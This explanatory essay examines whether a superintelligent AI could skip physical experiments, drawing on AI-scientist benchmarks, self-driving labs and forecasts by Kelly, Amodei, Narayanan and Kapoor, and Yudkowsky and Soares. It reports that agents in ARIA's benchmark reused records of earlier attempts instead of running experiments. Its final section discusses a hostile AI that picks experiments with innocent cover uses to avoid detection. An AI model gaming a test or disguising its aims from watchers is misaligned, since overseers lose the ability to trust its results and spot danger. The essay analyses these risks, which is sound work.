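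The AI in this test may also ask for experiments. Human assistants supply the result if scientists of the period could have obtained it, and they must arrange for any new experiment the AI designs to be carried out. A pass would therefore not show that reasoning can replace experiments. But comparing the number of experiments the AI requested with the number historical scientists needed would directly measure how many it could skip.

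Researchers can't run such a test by telling a current model to forget the last century. As *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, later knowledge still influences the answers, especially when it relates only indirectly to the question. Several groups have therefore trained new models on old texts alone. One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion *tokens*, or fragments of words, from English texts from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They scanned the old pages with conventional text-recognition software, because newer AI tools sometimes insert modern facts. According to the programmer Willison, they hope such models will answer Hassabis's question about general relativity, among others.

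Modern knowledge still gets into models trained on old texts, because archives misdate some documents and digitisation adds later material to others. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), summarises a feature in *Nature* on these projects and reports that Levine's 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the problem with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model with no knowledge from after its cut-off date should assign lower probability to descriptions of later events than to those of earlier ones, and it shouldn't be able to answer questions about the later events. A model that correctly answered a question about 1950 might have inferred the answer, but it more likely learned it from later text in its training data.

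Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt at rediscovery, with a model called Machina Mirabilis that learned only from texts written before 1900. Hla's page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, puts the original training text at 22 billion tokens. He then trained the model further on physics texts, and by trial and reward on observations that contradict them. He gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the *photoelectric effect*, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that depends on the light's colour. The model mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of 1905.

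These failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could infer. Hla's model was tiny compared with leading models, which developers train on many trillions of tokens. Einstein showed that the inference is possible, so a failure points to a weakness in the model rather than the data. A success would have been hard to interpret too, because Hla chose the puzzling observations with hindsight. He even supplied a thought experiment about a lift, which had helped Einstein see that acceleration resembles gravity.

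An earlier cut-off date would better test the claim that experiments would become obsolete. A model that derived general relativity from the texts of 1850 would have done so without Michelson and Morley's experiment or the most precise measurements of falling objects. That would be evidence that a better reasoner needs fewer experiments than people did.

### Prediction without a law

A model can also have plenty of data and still miss the law behind it. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law it had found, they got a different wrong law for each system. More orbits of the same kind might not have helped, because the model could do its task without the general law. Newton's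 law is valuable because it also covers tides, falling apples and unbuilt spacecraft, the kinds of cases where a designer would like to skip the experiment.

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new predictions and devices, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as relativity. By July 2026, AI had contributed to the first two but not, in their judgement, to the third.

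They don't think a lack of creativity is the obstacle, and cite AI's surprising solutions to old problems in mathematics. They argue that a machine can easily produce new ideas if it searches enough possibilities. It is harder to judge which idea is worth years of work and will lead to testable predictions. A machine could have general relativity on a list of candidate theories without having grounds to choose it. Mathematicians can check a new idea by proof, which helps to explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics. A physicist choosing between two consistent theories still needs an observation that fits only one of them.

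Shalyt and colleagues also consider the possibility that physics itself is the obstacle, because no simple and testable theories remain to be found. To separate the two explanations, they suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems find simple laws there but not in the real world, the real world may have no more simple, testable laws to find.

### Artificial worlds with hidden rules

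ARIA, the research agency for which Dalrymple developed his gatekeeper plan, had just tried something similar. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, an agent that uses a language model to investigate five virtual worlds. Each world has three to six instruments and about five rules, which differ from Earth's. After some initial observations, Albert proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, then runs one of the experiments. It repeats these steps until it thinks it has found all the rules or 24 hours have passed.

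With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all of the cause-and-effect rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the physics, ecology and genetics worlds. Scores had risen steeply in the preceding six months, and both companies have since released stronger models.

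ARIA's scoring was generous, as it counted only the best of three attempts in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. An agent could therefore gain by listing doubtful guesses along with the rules it had good evidence for, and an engineer using such a list would still want to test it. The worlds are also much simpler than real laboratories, with no faulty instruments or contaminated samples.

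Still, the results are some evidence that language models can do more than repeat rules they have read, because nobody had written these rules down for them. But the models found the rules by experiment, and could run as many experiments as the time allowed, so the study doesn't show that they can learn such rules without tests.

In a second ARIA task, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and every experiment reduced its score. ARIA ran each set-up 50 times. Letting the models write their own analysis programs, or keep notes on good strategies from one run to the next, helped surprisingly little. Writing programs sometimes helped a model search efficiently, but sometimes the model spent most of the run correcting its own code.

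ARIA also had to stop agents from reading the records of previous attempts, which some found in early runs and tried to use instead of repeating the experiments. This spoiled the benchmark, but ARIA says it was sensible, since old records are useful evidence. A superintelligence would presumably use the records of human science in the same way, and would need new experiments only for questions that the old ones had left open.

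## When physical experiments set the pace

If a superintelligence had to run even a few experiments on living cells or new alloys one after another, the time they took would limit how soon it could change anything outside computers.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly answered a scenario popular among people who expected an intelligence explosion. In it, a machine smarter than any human learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it has the parts of a tiny device that can build better devices. Kelly accepted that people could probably build such a machine, but he thought "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

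Kelly argued that some of the necessary facts are missing. Nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the published work doesn't contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and no machine could get from past nuclear experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because cell processes can't be rushed. A simulated cell could run faster, but somebody would have to check it against real cells at their normal speed. Kelly expected discoveries to come faster, but not all at once.

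He is still right about the missing facts in biology. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. His protein example is weaker now, because AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins, although it was trained on measured ones. He makes a good argument against a transformation overnight, but it gives little idea whether the transformation would take two years or fifty.

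*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often have all the facts they need long before anyone puts them together. The ancient Egyptians could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. The reply also lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: run each experiment faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Robots could already run 1,536 chemical tests at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. An AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber thousands of times, instead of dropping weights from a tower.

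Shrinking an experiment saves time when the size of the apparatus causes the delay. It doesn't shorten the trial of a drug meant to slow ageing over ten years, which is the kind of case Kelly had in mind. The reply suggests that artificial chemical networks might imitate a cell at higher speed, and that doctors might repair the damage of ageing without fully understanding cells. Either could be true, but nobody has shown it. The reply also concedes that real experiments would have to confirm any simulation. A LessWrong reader of *Think Twice* added that the slowest parts of a civilisation will hold back the rest, and gave particle accelerators as the best example.

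Kelly later withdrew part of his concession. Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* summarises a 2017 essay in which he called the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth.

### The shopping trip

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement addresses objections like Kelly's in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* and concedes that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours and the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is 2.5 times as fast.

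This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computers in 1967. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Here f is ⅔ and s is 10. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times as fast. But the shopper can also try to spend less time in the shop:

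| Time in the shop | Speed-up with the car | Speed-up with instant travel |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2.5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 4.3 | 6 |
| 15 minutes | 6.7 | 12 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 30 |

Once she has the car, halving the hour in the shop saves far more time than doubling the car's speed, which would only raise the overall speed-up from 2.5 to 2.7 times.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a real example. The company settled the design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, after the trials. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved about two days.

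Physical experiments in research come in rounds, and each round depends on the results of the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 30 months of thinking and ten rounds of experiments lasting three months each. Instant thinking would halve the total from 60 months to 30. If better-chosen experiments also cut the ten rounds to four, the project would take 12 months, making it five times as fast. If each round then took only one month, the project would take four months, making it 15 times as fast. So the speed of thought matters less than how far intelligence can reduce the number and length of the rounds. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a more general model along similar lines in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of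 the bottlenecks.

### A century of biology in ten years

Anthropic's chief executive, the biophysicist Dario Amodei (2024), imagines in *Machines of Loving Grace* millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would benefit from added intelligence if nothing else changed. He lists five things that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

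Amodei guesses that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years' progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one. These views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay and laboratories can run many at once, even though 1,000 years' progress in ten years is the same average rate as 100 in one. Suppose every major discovery needs five rounds of experiments, each lasting six months. The first year would then bring no discoveries, however many laboratories there were. Ten years would allow a chain of four discoveries, each building on the one before, and laboratories could pursue hundreds of such chains in parallel.

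He thinks a shortage of talent now limits biology more than slow experiments do, because a few researchers make many of the big discoveries and could often have made them sooner. His example is CRISPR, the gene-editing method, which biologists developed from part of the bacterial immune system. He writes that they had known of this component since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Slow thinking explains less of that delay than he suggests. Biologists noticed the odd repeated DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, so they spent some of those years learning what it was.

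Amodei also blames the slowness of clinical trials largely on drugs that barely work. The statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. But Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes the large trials that confirm a treatment works from small early ones, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body. A stronger drug is easier to confirm, but researchers must first learn enough to design it.

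Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks limits outside the AI will make this matter less than people imagine. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seems to picture AI as fast human experts and gives no reason why it should stop at that level. This matters for his forecast because a much better scientist might need two rounds of experiments where the best human needs five.

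### Speed limits in society

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them each happen at their own pace.

In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, and he cites self-driving cars, which took decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes two delays that follow from his view: developers have to wait while their systems run into failures in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects.

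*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates the first delay for driverless cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this, while ten thousand would take less than seven weeks. The second delay then matters more, because somebody has to allow ten thousand unproven cars on the road.

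Narayanan and Kapoor addressed self-improvement more directly in a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better technical design can't remove them. But these obstacles depend on intelligence more than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. A better-designed AI could plan more informative trials, or find a safer way to run them that more people would accept. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the idea of strict speed limits.

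### Six substitutes for an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares think the need for experiments constrains an AI much less than it seems to, because thinking can replace some experiments and shorten others. The supplement lists six ways to do this.

A reasoner can find the answer in old data. Their example is general relativity, which they say went eight years without a test on new data. They say this didn't hold science back, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The wait was less than four years. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and British astronomers measured the bending of starlight in May 1919. Eight years is right only if you count from his first prediction of the bending, in 1911, which was half the correct value. Their main point still holds, and a different example supports it better. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an earlier version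 of the theory to calculate the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and got about 18 arcseconds a century. The finished theory gave the observed 43. So astronomers' existing records were enough to favour the finished theory over the earlier, wrong version.

They also mention robots that learn to move in pure simulation. That is a fair reply to Kelly, but it doesn't support rhollerith, who expected simulation to disappear too.

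A reasoner can also look for a faster test. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University began measuring chemical reactions while they were still under way, instead of waiting for each one to settle. Their automated laboratory varies the mixture continuously and records a result every half second, which gives at least ten times as much data as the old method.

Another option is to run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If a test is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of nine independent runs is right 98 per cent of the time. This works only if the runs fail for unrelated reasons. If a drug works in mice but not in people, nine mouse experiments will all give the same wrong answer about people.

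One experiment can also combine several tests, though the results are harder to interpret. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests, but a chemist can find it with ten tests run at the same time. She numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and mixes ten pools. Pool 1 contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, pool 2 does the same for the second digit, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive pool and 0 for each negative one gives the number of the contaminated sample. This works only if a single sample is contaminated. If samples 3 and 5 both are (011 and 101 in their last three digits), the last three pools test positive, and the chemist wrongly identifies sample 7 (111).

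Better instruments can shorten every later experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single bacterium that makes all the drugs an AI wants to try, or one that obeys radio signals, so that the AI needn't wait for human technicians. Nobody has built either for this purpose. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which they say finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, with most of the work done in the last two years. Official figures confirm the early finish and the saving, but the fastest progress came earlier. Coverage of the genome rose from about 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent in roughly fifteen months, ending in 2000, three years before the project finished. About 8 per cent of the genome was still missing in 2003, and other researchers completed it in 2022 with newer machines. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories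 can divide it into millions of pieces and read them in any order, whereas finding out what a gene does often takes one experiment after another.

Finally, a designer can skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. GPS engineers took a similar approach, according to Neil Ashby's *Relativity in the Global Positioning System* (2003). A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about twenty days, found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the predicted 446.5, and then switched it on. The flexible design let them launch before everyone was convinced, but they still ran a test to decide whether to use the correction. The supplement also uses GPS as an example, but it says the engineers gave satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and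 one that didn't.

Such designs also require a lot of resources when there is more than one uncertainty. Six independent questions with ten possible answers each give a million combinations, and the device still fails if the true combination is not among them.

### Getting a technology right at the first attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast programmers, who experiment constantly because trials are cheap, with the builders of space probes, who take great care to get the design right before launch. For example, the crane that lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars in 2012 worked the first time, although engineers could not test the whole landing on Earth, where the air is much thicker and gravity is stronger. They managed without a full test because they had tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flown the radar on a helicopter, and simulated the landing many times.

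Some people think a superintelligence could do without physical experiments. In an online debate about machines built atom by atom, one participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories. They would have a billion years to think and a limited budget for simulation, but could run almost no experiments. The participant gave the group around a 40 per cent chance of inventing the technology, and thought a superintelligence would do better. An opponent who works on such machines answered "absolutely not". He compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding behind his back, which a billion years of thought wouldn't help anyone do.

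The comparison is unfair, because nothing in the world's libraries depends on his fingers, while the laws of chemistry have affected every recorded chemical experiment. His better argument came from his own field, where the most accurate simulations take far too much computing, so researchers use simpler ones that leave out some of the forces. These simulations had made very precise predictions about certain reactions, but the reactions went differently in the laboratory. Without a laboratory, the team wouldn't know which of the omitted forces mattered. It also couldn't rely on published results, since many are wrong and it couldn't repeat the experiments.

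The other side replied that such a team, given everything people knew in 1900, could probably have designed an aeroplane or a rocket by making it much stronger than necessary. The opponent called this hindsight, because we choose examples we already know are possible.

The history of the aeroplane supports both of them a little. The Wright brothers' first gliders produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. From those flights, and from tests of up to 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, they concluded that a standard constant for air pressure, which engineers had used for more than a century, was about 50 per cent too high. The imaginary team would have had the wrong figure in its library, but also a much better one that the astronomer Samuel Langley had published in 1891. It could have noticed the conflict and made the wings large enough to work with either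 figure. It would have had more trouble with errors that no other publication contradicted.

Another optimistic argument is that an AI needn't solve every hard problem, because it can avoid designs whose behaviour it can't predict and prepare backups for the rest. If each of three plans has a 94 per cent chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.98 per cent. This calculation doesn't hold if all three plans rely on the same false belief about chemistry, because their failures would no longer be independent.

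### What AI-directed laboratories have needed

Since 2025, laboratories where AI chooses the experiments and robots do most of the work have given some idea of how many rounds of testing current systems need. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), Nilmani Singh, Huimin Zhao and colleagues improved two enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, in four rounds over four weeks. They tested fewer than 500 variants of each, and one enzyme became 26 times as active at neutral pH. An enzyme with 300 building blocks has 5,700 variants that differ in one block and about 16 million that differ in two, so the AI tested only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

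In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it cut the cost to 40 per cent below the best earlier result. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. At MIT, a system called CRESt took three months to explore over 900 chemical compositions and run 3,500 tests, and it found a better fuel-cell catalyst.

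These projects used few rounds with many experiments in each, as Amodei's forecast requires. They also had quick measurements and a clear score to improve. None involved waiting for an animal to age or inventing a new kind of technology.

The number of experiments the AI saved is harder to measure, because hardly anyone repeats a whole project without it. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that made a comparison, and finds that the AI typically reached a given result with about a sixth as many experiments as a reference method, such as choosing at random. The saving tended to be larger with more ingredients or settings to adjust. Running a sixth as many experiments takes a sixth of the time only if the laboratory runs them one after another. In a laboratory that tests thousands of mixtures at once, the same saving may lower costs without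 shortening the project.

A superintelligence would presumably reduce laboratory work further. But the limit of that reduction isn't yet clear from these systems, and every project in this group went back to the laboratory several times before reaching its result.

### Time to notice

Kelly told his readers they could relax. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude more carefully that the long chain of steps between a new capability and its effects gives people many chances to intervene, so governments should worry less about how fast AI improves and more about how people deploy it. They don't extend this to deliberate misuse, and in May 2026 they stressed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their hopes for limiting misuse depend on strengthening society's defences and on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

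Amodei has never treated slow experiments as a reason for calm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his definition of powerful AI from the earlier essay and says this is the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect a hostile superintelligence to look for the plan that needs the fewest slow tests.

The opponent in the debate about atomic machines thought such plans would be easy to see coming. In his view, developing the technology would take years of work with equipment that no laboratory has ready, so nobody could do it in secret. His critic thought this hardly mattered, because weaker AI systems would overtake people by other means first.

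How much time people get therefore depends on which danger comes first. An AI that attacks computer networks can practice on other computers, quickly and in private. Developing a new physical technology takes materials, deliveries and usually people, all of which leave records. But people will recognize those records as a warning only if they understand what the experiments are for. A laboratory that tests 36,000 mixtures in a few months looks much the same from outside whether its purpose is good or bad, and an AI that expects to be watched can choose experiments that also have an innocent use.
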